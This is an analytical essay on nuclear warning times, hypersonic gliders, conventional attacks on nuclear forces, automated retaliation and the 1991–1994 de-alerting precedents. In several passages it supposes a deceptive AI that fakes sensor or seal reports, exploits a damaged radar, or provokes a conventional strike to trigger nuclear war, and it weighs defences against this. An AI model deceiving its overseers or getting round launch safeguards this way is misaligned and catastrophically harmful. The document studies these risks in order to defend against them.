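Hypersonic weapons fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way. A large rocket accelerates the longest-range type, the boost-glide vehicle, then releases it to glide to its target. The World Economic Forum's *Hindering the spread of a new class of weapon* (2017) reprinted a warning from RAND that countries facing such missiles might adopt launch on warning. RAND's *U.S.-Russia-China Cooperation Could Hinder the Proliferation of Hypersonic Missiles* (2017) urged the three countries not to export them and said less than a decade remained to stop their spread.

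Over long distances, a ballistic missile can arrive sooner than a hypersonic glider. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated an American experimental glider and a ballistic missile launched on the same type of rocket. The ballistic missile arrived first if it flew a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter than usual. If it flew the normal high arc, the glider arrived first, but only modestly sooner. Air resistance slows the glider, and one that starts at 6 kilometres per second loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometres.

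Its low path matters more, because the curve of the Earth hides it from radar for longer. Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, modelled how much warning a glider attack would give. His supplement to the article includes a formula for the distance at which a radar can first detect an object at height *h*:

√(2*Rh* + *R*²θ²) − *R*θ.

Here *R* is about 8,500 kilometres (the Earth's radius, enlarged by a third because air bends radar waves), and θ is the angle of the radar beam above the horizon, in radians. With its beam at 2.5 degrees, the radar detects a glider at a height of 35 kilometres from about 500 kilometres away. If it were powerful enough, it could detect a ballistic warhead at a height of 1,000 kilometres from roughly 3,800 kilometres away.

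Acton calculated the warning time for two attacks, assuming the radar was 500 kilometres in front of the target. The table subtracts seven minutes for the order and launch from his figures, and allows no time for crews to judge the signal.

| First sensor to detect the glider | Warning from 11,000 km | Left to decide | Warning from 3,500 km | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellite | 37 minutes | 30 minutes | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
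| Missile-warning radar | 7 minutes | None | 7 minutes | None |
| Air-defence radar | 4 minutes | None | 4 minutes | None |

For weapons with a range of 3,000 kilometres, RAND estimates that a ground radar would detect a ballistic warhead about 12 minutes before impact and a glider about six minutes before (quoted in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons Primer*, 2019).

A country with infrared satellites keeps most of its warning time, because the satellites detect a glider's rocket as easily as any other. They can also follow the glider itself, since its surface can exceed 1,000°C, whereas a warhead coasting through space is usually no hotter than a warm room. Tracy and Wright calculated that the older American warning satellites could detect a typical glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, and newer ones almost to the end. They concluded that gliders were unlikely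 to reduce a country's response time meaningfully.

That conclusion is convincing only if leaders are willing to act on satellite data alone. Under dual phenomenology, a radar must also confirm the attack, and by then a president would have no time left to decide. Dropping the radar requirement would restore the 30 minutes, but an AI would then have only one kind of sensor to deceive. Satellites can detect the glider's hot surface after they detect the rocket's flame, but this second detection doesn't replace the radar, because both signals are infrared and may pass through the same software.

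Gliders also make an attack harder to interpret. Lingel (2025) notes that defenders can't predict the point of impact early, which leaves less time to decide. Satellites narrow the range of possible targets as the glider slows. In Tracy and Wright's model, a glider too cool for the newer satellites to detect could still turn up to 200 kilometres sideways, threatening an area about the size of Pennsylvania. A leader might not know until late in the flight whether the target was a missile field, a capital or an ordinary air base.

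RAND's warning therefore applies most strongly to countries that have radars but no early-warning satellites. Acton thought such a country would probably get no useful warning of a glider attack. In 2015 he expected China to have early-warning satellites before the United States could deploy gliders against it, and the Pentagon now reports that China has such satellites.

### Non-nuclear attacks on nuclear forces

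Conventional counterforce means using precise non-nuclear weapons against an enemy's nuclear launchers, bombers, radars and command posts. A no-first-use pledge allows such attacks, because the attacker uses no nuclear weapon.

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 showed how little warning conventional strikes can give. Ukrainian agents had hidden small drones in lorries and driven them close to the bases, one of which was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The drones attacked bombers that Russia had been using to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. Some of these bombers could also carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials later estimated that about 20 were hit and around ten of those destroyed.

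Satellites and missile-warning radars could not have detected this attack in advance because it began a few kilometres from the targets. Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use if an enemy attacks facilities whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response. But Russia answered with conventional strikes, which is some evidence that a state with many other nuclear weapons can absorb such a loss without using them. A country with only a few launchers might have reacted differently.

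Silos are much harder to destroy with conventional weapons, but may not be immune. Acton estimated, with wide uncertainty, that a hypothetical glider carrying a warhead that burrows before it explodes might penetrate about one and a half times as deep as the heaviest American bunker-busting bomb. The lids on some Soviet silos were about a metre thick, so a direct hit would very probably destroy the missile. A near miss might also work, but the weapon would have to land within metres of the silo, because the crater would be only about four metres in radius. An attacker would need at least one glider for each silo, and hundreds launched together would look much like a nuclear attack.

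In a 2018 article, *Escalation through Entanglement*, Acton warned more broadly about the satellites, radars and communication links that nuclear and conventional forces increasingly share. An enemy losing a conventional war might attack American warning satellites because they also help defend troops abroad, and Washington might fear that the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike. Acton called this "misinterpreted warning". He also feared that a state losing its command system piece by piece might use nuclear weapons while it still could.

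Something close to this happened in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian missile-warning radar at Armavir. Russia did not treat the attack as the start of a nuclear war, but the damage left it less able to check whether an alarm was false. The danger would be greater if the United States attacked such a radar, because Russia would have to consider whether American missiles were about to follow.

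Such an attack would also help a deceptive AI. The damage would be real and anyone could confirm it, so the AI would only have to supply a false explanation. If it also reported missiles approaching through the gap in radar coverage, officers would no longer have the sensor most likely to disprove the report.

### Attacks before launch

American officials call efforts to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off "left of launch", because they come before launch on a timeline drawn from left to right. These efforts include cyberattacks and sabotage as well as air or missile strikes. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term to a 2014 memo between the US Army and Navy chiefs, and says the approach had some success against North Korean missile tests. A 2019 Pentagon review made attacks on missiles before launch part of American missile defence. Laura Grego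 of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected at the time that this amounted to a first-strike capability, and that Russia and China would not accept the American description of it as defence.

These operations depend on predicting a launch, and the magazine reports growing interest in using AI for this. Its main example is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract for AI that supports strategic decisions. Rhombus's system made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. The other 7,000 average about 19 wrong predictions a day. The magazine doesn't show that the United States would attack based on such a prediction. Rhombus also says it once helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations.

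An AI trying to start a nuclear war might find it easier to provoke a conventional strike first. If it persuaded an American president that North Korea was about to launch, the president might refuse to use a nuclear weapon on that evidence but agree to bomb the launchers or disable their communications. That would be a real attack on North Korea's nuclear forces, and its leaders might fire whatever they had left. This could happen without the AI faking a missile in flight or the president breaking a no-first-use pledge.

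War games suggest that players are willing to take the first of these steps. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. In a tense crisis, many players who had a way to hack the opponent's nuclear command system used it. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups that had this ability went on to launch a nuclear attack.

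To prevent this chain of events, a no-first-use pledge would also have to cover conventional and cyber attacks on nuclear forces. That would be a much larger concession for the United States, because it would have to give up some of its missile defence plans.

### What this means for de-alerting and ride-out

A long conventional campaign is a serious problem for de-alerted missiles. If an attacker could destroy 5% of the remaining missiles every hour, a missile that takes nine hours to restore would have a 63% chance of surviving that long (0.95⁹). One that needs a day would have a 29% chance, and one that needs a week would have almost none. No country is known to be able to sustain that rate against the 400 American silos, where it would mean destroying 20 in the first hour, but against a force of 50 launchers it would mean destroying only two or three. Storing warheads in distant depots,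 which is the best physical barrier against a slow deception, is therefore also the measure most exposed to a slow attack. The attacker might also find the depots, roads and crews easier to hit than the silos.

Keeping a silo missile on alert, however, saves it from a conventional strike only if someone fires it before the strike lands, and firing it at a country that has used only conventional weapons would start a nuclear war. A state that keeps a no-first-use pledge would therefore lose its silo missiles to such an attack whether or not they were on alert. The objection to de-alerting is stronger if the conventional strikes might be the first stage of a nuclear attack. It is also stronger for mobile missiles, since crews can move ready launchers out of danger without firing them.

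Ride-out doesn't depend on the warning time that gliders take away, because a president who intends to wait for confirmed nuclear explosions can do so whether radar detects the weapon 12 minutes before impact or six. Waiting until the weapons are due would also expose a false report of gliders, though checking would be harder than for ballistic missiles. Officials wouldn't know exactly where the gliders were supposed to land, so they would have to check many places instead of a few. Even so, an hour without an explosion anywhere would be strong evidence that no such attack had taken place, since Acton's glider needed 37 minutes to fly 11,000 kilometres.

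Conventional strikes threaten ride-out more than hypersonic speed does. The policy relies on communications that survive an attack, and an enemy could destroy many of them without causing the nuclear explosion the president is waiting for. The president would have to decide in advance how to respond to such an attack. Better-protected links would help, as would a public warning that attacks on them would bring severe conventional retaliation. Threatening nuclear retaliation instead would give a deceptive AI another event it could fake to trigger a launch.

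### Automating retaliation

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed the opposite response in War on the Rocks, writing that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones would leave people too little time to respond, and that an enemy might destroy the American command system before anyone could order retaliation.

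Their best precedent is Perimetr, or Dead Hand, the Russian backup system that acts only after sensors report nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership is lost. It is only partly automatic. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once those conditions were met, the Soviet version passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to launch the missiles.

A leader who trusts such a system to retaliate has less reason to fire on warning, and Perimetr, like a ride-out policy, allows a launch only after nuclear explosions. But conventional attacks weaken its safeguards. Strikes on command posts that cut off the leadership would meet one of its conditions for launch. If the system was switched on, an AI would then have to fake only the nuclear explosions and get past one officer.

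Lowther and McGiffin also overstate the loss of time, at least for the United States, whose satellites would detect a glider's launch. Their stronger point is that a first strike might kill the leaders, but that doesn't require faster retaliation if the submarines can wait.

Governments may also be tempted to automate for a less defensive reason, to make nuclear threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the leader making it would probably die in that war, but a computer does not fear death. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with two surveys of the British public and one of members of parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version President Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI launches automatically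 if Russian warning systems detect the NATO forces.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 percentage points | No significant change |
| Willingness to defy it | Strong opposition to defying it rose from 10.9% to 20% | Support for defying it fell by about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | No significant change |

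The second public survey, of about 1,060 people, used milder wording. Automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. The MPs became more willing to back down without thinking nuclear use more likely, which is harder to explain. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a machine.

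This is modest evidence that automation could help a state coerce others. Respondents were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, which real governments would struggle to do. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a state might bluff, and think most leaders are unlikely to take a step as extreme as automation. They also warn that hackers could exploit an automated system to start a war between their enemies.

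A fully automated launch system would remove the last person a deceiver has to convince. In 1983 Petrov could question whether an attack with only five missiles made sense, whereas an automated system would only check whether its launch conditions had been met. In the earlier example, two sensors with a tenth of their errors in common jointly reported a nonexistent attack about once every 14 months. Staff could investigate and reject each report, but a system that launched on those two signals alone would start a war the first time. Adding conditions would make accidents rarer but would help less against an AI that could meet several of them at once.

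An automated threat deters only if the other side knows what will trigger it, but announcing the trigger also tells a deceiver what to fake. In the survey's scenario, a false report of a few NATO aircraft would be enough, even if no one believed that a nuclear attack was under way. MPs did not expect automation to cause more accidents, perhaps because they trusted governments to test the system first. But tests for ordinary malfunctions would reveal little about how the system would respond to deception.

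### Making the lost minutes matter less

Instead of automating, a country can stop depending on launching before enemy missiles land. An enemy that shortens the warning from 30 minutes to seven then gains little, because the country never planned to launch in that time. Schwartz and Horowitz also consider stronger second-strike forces the surest protection against automated threats, and expect such forces to reduce the temptation to automate. They propose a binding agreement against automated launch as well, though they accept that verifying it might be impossible.

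This advice is much easier for the United States to follow than for a state that fears losing its leader and most of its launchers in one attack. Such a state could authorise several officers in protected posts to retaliate if the leader died. Any one of them might be deceived, but the state could require two to agree, each with separate reports of what had exploded. That would preserve a human check but add some delay, which would matter little if the launchers could survive that long.

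## Whether de-alerting can be carried out, checked and kept: 1991 and 1994

In the autumn of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union began taking thousands of nuclear weapons off alert by presidential announcement, without a treaty. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, but the missiles stayed as ready to launch as before. These two cases are the best evidence on whether governments can make their nuclear weapons slower to launch, prove it to a rival and keep them that way.

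### What the two sides did in 1991 and 1992

President George H. W. Bush announced the first Presidential Nuclear Initiatives in a televised speech on 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow. According to Blair and colleagues, he acted on the advice of General Lee Butler, who then ran the strategic forces. Bush ordered the bombers that had been on alert for decades to stand down immediately, and crews soon unloaded and stored their weapons. He also ended the alert for 450 Minuteman II silo missiles and for the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines, and all these steps took only a few days.

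Bailey and Barish describe how the silo missiles went out of service in stages. Crews removed the launch-enable panels from the control centres and put safety switches in place at the silos within days. Later they took out the warheads and the missiles. The last Minuteman II silo remained until the end of 1997.

Bush's orders also covered tactical weapons, the shorter-range arms meant for use on battlefields and at sea. He ordered the destruction of all the ground-launched ones and took the naval ones off surface ships, attack submarines and maritime aircraft. He also cancelled a mobile missile and a rail-based version of the MX, both still in development.

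Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October. He ordered more than 500 land-based missiles and six missile submarines to be deactivated, promised to keep his bombers at low readiness and confined the rail-based missiles to their garrisons. Naval tactical weapons were to go to central depots and air-defence warheads to central bases. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) describes a second pair of announcements, by Bush on 28 January 1992 and by the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, the next day. Russia declared in 1992 that it had halved its missile-submarine patrols and would cut them further, according to Kristensen and McKinzie.

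Koch calculates that the American stockpile fell by 50% between 1990 and 1994, a larger numerical cut than in any other period so short.

### How much of this was de-alerting

Reformers often cite 1991 as proof that de-alerting works, but Bailey and Barish object that this confuses de-alerting with unilateral reductions and deactivation. In their terms, a unilateral reduction removes a weapon from the force without an arms control agreement. Deactivation takes a weapon off alert early because it is already due for retirement, so nobody needs to be able to bring it back. De-alerting applies only to weapons that stay in the active force. By these definitions, Bush's 1991 orders look less like a precedent for de-alerting.

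| Weapons | What happened to them | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic bombers | Stayed in service, with their weapons in storage | De-alerting |
| 450 Minuteman II missiles | Retired under the START I treaty | Deactivation |
| Missiles on ten Poseidon submarines | Retired under START I | Deactivation, though Bailey and Barish do not list them |
| Ground-launched tactical weapons | Destroyed | Reduction |
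| Naval tactical weapons | Mostly destroyed; some cruise missiles stored ashore | Mostly reduction |

The bombers were therefore the only strategic weapons that the United States took off alert in 1991 and kept in service. They had contributed least to the danger of a mistaken war, because a president can recall a bomber after take-off.

Bailey and Barish make the same complaint about the 1997 plan by Blair and colleagues, most of which they regard as early retirement rather than de-alerting. By contrast, J. D. Crouch, an assistant secretary of defense, told reporters at a Pentagon briefing on the 2001 posture review that de-alerting usually meant taking off alert the weapons a government had decided to retire. Kristensen and McKinzie point out that this definition would exclude the bombers.

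The distinction matters less for preventing a mistaken launch than Bailey and Barish suggest. A Minuteman II with its ignition circuit broken could not have been fired on a false warning, whatever the Pentagon planned to do with it afterwards. But the 1991 de-alerting provides no evidence about returning missiles to alert, the step critics fear most, because nobody had to keep crews trained or parts in stock for missiles that were due to be scrapped.

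The bombers provide some evidence about keeping a de-alerted force in working order, and not all of it is reassuring. In 2007 a B-52 flew across the United States carrying six nuclear cruise missiles without anyone realising they were aboard. The Pentagon's inquiry recommended that part of the bomber force always be dedicated to the nuclear mission, and the Air Force added a fourth B-52 squadron so that one squadron could concentrate on nuclear work for six months at a time. Kristensen and McKinzie don't blame de-alerting for the incident, but it is the kind of lapse Bailey and Barish had predicted for forces that seldom practise. The problem could also be fixed without putting the bombers back on alert.

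NATO's fighter-bombers are a less familiar precedent than the Minuteman II but a better one, because NATO slowed down weapons that it meant to keep. In 1995 it lengthened the time needed to ready the aircraft for a nuclear mission from minutes to weeks, and in 2002 to months. The aircraft stayed in service, and at some bases the bombs stayed too, in vaults under the aircraft shelters. The change was easier to accept than it would be for silo-based missiles, which an enemy could destroy within half an hour.

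### Why it was possible

The Soviet Union was collapsing in 1991. According to Blair and colleagues, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff held the power to launch Soviet nuclear weapons for three days during the August coup. The United States had an obvious interest in getting Soviet warheads moved from the field into depots, and the quickest way to ask for this was to offer to do the same with its own.

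Bush also chose not to negotiate. NATO had wanted to tie the removal of nuclear artillery shells from Europe to the outcome of talks with Moscow, but Bush said talks "would only perpetuate these systems". The National Security Archive (2016) concludes from declassified documents that his initiatives drew partly on proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

The military gave up little, since START I would have eliminated the strategic missiles anyway. Bailey and Barish say that taking tactical weapons off ships was largely a way to save money on training and security, and that cost was also a reason for standing down the bombers.

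Fear of a re-alerting race did not prevent de-alerting in 1991. In 1989 Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had warned in a letter that loading nuclear weapons back onto ships as tension rose "could send an unintended and possibly exaggerated signal". Two years later he carried out the order to unload them. Kristensen and McKinzie conclude that, despite such warnings, none of the steps taken since 1991 has proved destabilising. That is true, but most of the weapons were destroyed before any crisis could test whether reloading them would cause alarm.

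### What lasted

Without a treaty, both governments could act within days, but they never agreed on starting numbers, inspections or a way to settle complaints. American officials later complained, notably in 2004, that Russia had not finished carrying out its promises on tactical weapons. Russian officials replied that they were keeping their word, and that the initiatives had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. Nobody outside Russia could settle the question, because Moscow had never said how many such weapons it had, and its promise to store some and destroy others left room for argument. The missiles due for retirement under START I caused less trouble because that treaty had its own inspections.

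Other changes were due more to a lack of money than to policy. Russia's submarine patrols fell to zero in 2002, then recovered to about five a year over the next decade. In 2012 its rocket forces planned to nearly double the time their mobile missiles spent in the field. A force that is less ready for lack of money will probably regain its readiness when funding returns.

Russia has also not always followed an American lead. From 2005 the United States cut nearly all its land-based missiles to one warhead each, as the START II treaty would have required, even though Russia had abandoned that treaty after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Russia kept several warheads on many of its own missiles. Blair and colleagues had expected Russia to follow if Washington moved first. Moscow did so in 1991, when it could hardly afford the weapons it was giving up, but not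 later. Bailey and Barish had warned of something similar, that Russia would have less reason to ratify a treaty if the United States would make its cuts anyway.

### The detargeting agreement of 1994

Detargeting means removing an adversary's targets from a missile's stored aim points while leaving the missile ready to launch. Officers at US Strategic Command worked on the idea with their Russian counterparts for about 18 months, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), and the commander of Russia's rocket forces flew to Omaha in December 1993 to finalize the agreement.

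Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced in Moscow on 14 January 1994 that by 30 May the strategic missiles under their command would "not be targeted". Their declaration, printed in the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), also said that the two countries would no longer operate their forces from day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries".

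According to the Federation of American Scientists, American Trident and MX missiles could go without target information, but the Minuteman III's older computers needed a constant reference for alignment, so crews changed their targets to points in the ocean.

The missiles' readiness did not change, since crews could restore the targets in seconds or minutes. Kristensen and McKinzie quote Strategic Command as accepting the plan because it had political potential but "no deterrent or war fighting impact".

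Supporters claimed a narrower benefit, that a missile launched by accident would not hit a city or a base. *Strategic Detargeting*, an article in The Moscow Times, argued that this was worth having while Russia was in danger of losing control of a weapon. But anyone who seized a missile and could launch it might also be able to give it a target.

Blair disputed even the claim about accidents. He and his co-authors wrote that a Russian missile launched without a programmed target would automatically return to its primary wartime target, such as a silo in Montana or a command post in Washington, and that neither country can order a missile to destroy itself in flight. If he was right, a Russian missile launched by accident would still hit the United States, while an American Minuteman would fall into the sea. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers Confusing Detargeting Pledge* (1997)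 treats his claim about Russian missiles as disputed, and nobody outside Russia's rocket forces could test it.

Nobody could check the rest of the agreement either. The White House's *Mutual Detargeting of Strategic Nuclear Systems* (1994) relied on Russia's word that its measures were comparable to the American ones. *Nukes Without Targets*, another article in The Moscow Times, reported that some observers called the deal "totally unverifiable", but it argued that the deal had far-reaching implications for nuclear planning.

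The promise spread quickly because it required so little. Britain signed a declaration with Russia in February 1994, and a defence minister told Parliament two weeks later that it would "not affect our planned warhead deployment" (Hansard, 1994). China made similar agreements with Russia in 1994 and with the United States in 1998. In 2000, all five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty declared that none of their weapons were targeted at any state. The five left the promise out of their joint statement at the treaty's next successful review, in 2010.

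### Which changes a rival could check

After these two episodes the Pentagon came to oppose further steps, in large part because of concerns about verification. Ted Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress in April 1999 that many de-alerting measures could not be verified. He said those that could, such as removing warheads, would be "highly destabilizing in a crisis", because putting the warheads back might set off a dangerous chain of events.

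Warner was right that if taking a missile off alert is slow and bulky enough work for a satellite to see, putting it back on alert will be visible too. Kristensen and McKinzie reply that both countries already plan to raise readiness in a crisis by sending out submarines, dispersing forces and loading more warheads, and that a rival would probably read those moves as preparations to strike. Any danger in visibly raising readiness therefore exists already, which weakens Warner's objection as a reason to prefer the present posture, though de-alerting would give a rival more such moves to misread.

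Blair and colleagues thought existing tools could check most of their plan. What each could show is uneven.

| Means of checking | What it could confirm | What it would miss | Needs the other side's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Submarines in port, bombers on a runway, crews removing warheads from silos | A switch inside a silo, a target in a computer, the readiness of a submarine at sea | No |
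| Visiting inspectors | That warheads are missing from the missiles they examine | Work done after they leave, spare warheads elsewhere, submarines at sea | Yes |
| Electronic seals | That nobody has put a removed part back | Hidden missiles that never had a seal | Yes |

Inspectors can visit only a sample of silos, so their chance of detecting cheating depends on its scale. Suppose a country has removed the warheads from 400 missiles and secretly puts 20 back. Inspectors who visited ten silos at random would find at least one of the 20 about 40% of the time, and those who visited 40 would do so about 88% of the time. If the country had rearmed only four missiles, ten visits would find one about 10% of the time. Inspections are therefore fairly good at ruling out the large-scale cheating that a disarming strike would require. They would often miss a handful of ready missiles, but a rival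 with submarines at sea could accept that risk.

### Whether AI would help the checking or corrupt it

AI could compare today's satellite pictures of every silo with last month's and flag the silos where something has moved, which would let analysts watch hundreds of sites instead of a few. People could still look at the flagged pictures and, where the activity is visible, buy commercial images to see whether the same lorries appear. These checks are a reasonable defence against an AI that invents or hides activity, provided analysts keep the original pictures and somebody outside the system examines a sample of the pictures the AI didn't flag.

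The defence fails when cameras cannot see the change being reported. If an AI reported that a rival's submarines had gone from modified alert to full alert, there would be no picture to contradict it. The harder a de-alerting measure is to verify, the easier it is for a deceiver to claim that the rival has abandoned it. Participants in the older debate worried about cheating by governments and had no reason to consider this risk.

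Seals have a different weakness. A seal that stops reporting may have failed by accident or been tampered with. If each of 400 seals failed by accident once in ten years, there would be about 40 failures a year, or one every nine days. In quiet times, a visit would settle the cause of each failure. During a crisis, a deceiver might need only to make several real or invented failures look like a pattern of re-alerting. An agreement could reduce this danger by letting the accused country invite inspectors to the silo immediately. The visit might take a day or more to arrange, which would be too late to help with a report of missiles in flight, but it could disprove a false claim of re-alerting before the claim led to actual re-alerting.

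### Conditions in 2026

Fewer means of checking exist now than when Blair and colleagues wrote. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, Sokov and Potter (2018) described the fabric of American–Russian nuclear reductions as "unravelling" and asked what relevance the 1991 approach still had. They feared for New START and for the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which ended in 2019. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

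The treaty's data exchanges were useful as well as its inspections. In 2012, Kristensen and McKinzie used the exchanged data to work out that only six or seven Russian submarines might be carrying missiles at any given time. With the treaty gone, each country has only its own satellites and other intelligence. The first tool in the table is therefore the only one still in use that doesn't need another country's permission.

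Most of the world's governments want readiness lowered. In December 2007 the UN General Assembly called for it by 139 votes to 3, with the United States, Britain and France against, and in 2012 Kristensen and McKinzie wrote that such calls had come "repeatedly and overwhelmingly". The votes are not binding and have had no visible effect on the forces. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that about 1,940 warheads were on alert worldwide in 2012, and Kristensen and Korda estimate 2,100 to 2,200 for January 2026. The methods may differ slightly, but there is no sign of a fall.

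Repeating what Bush did would be harder for a president now. The military has fewer weapons it is ready to give up, and Russia is no longer desperate to cut its costs. Congress also now bars lowering the readiness of the silo missiles, a limit Bush did not face. A president could probably still reduce the submarines' readiness and invite Moscow to do the same, but neither government could tell whether the other had done it.
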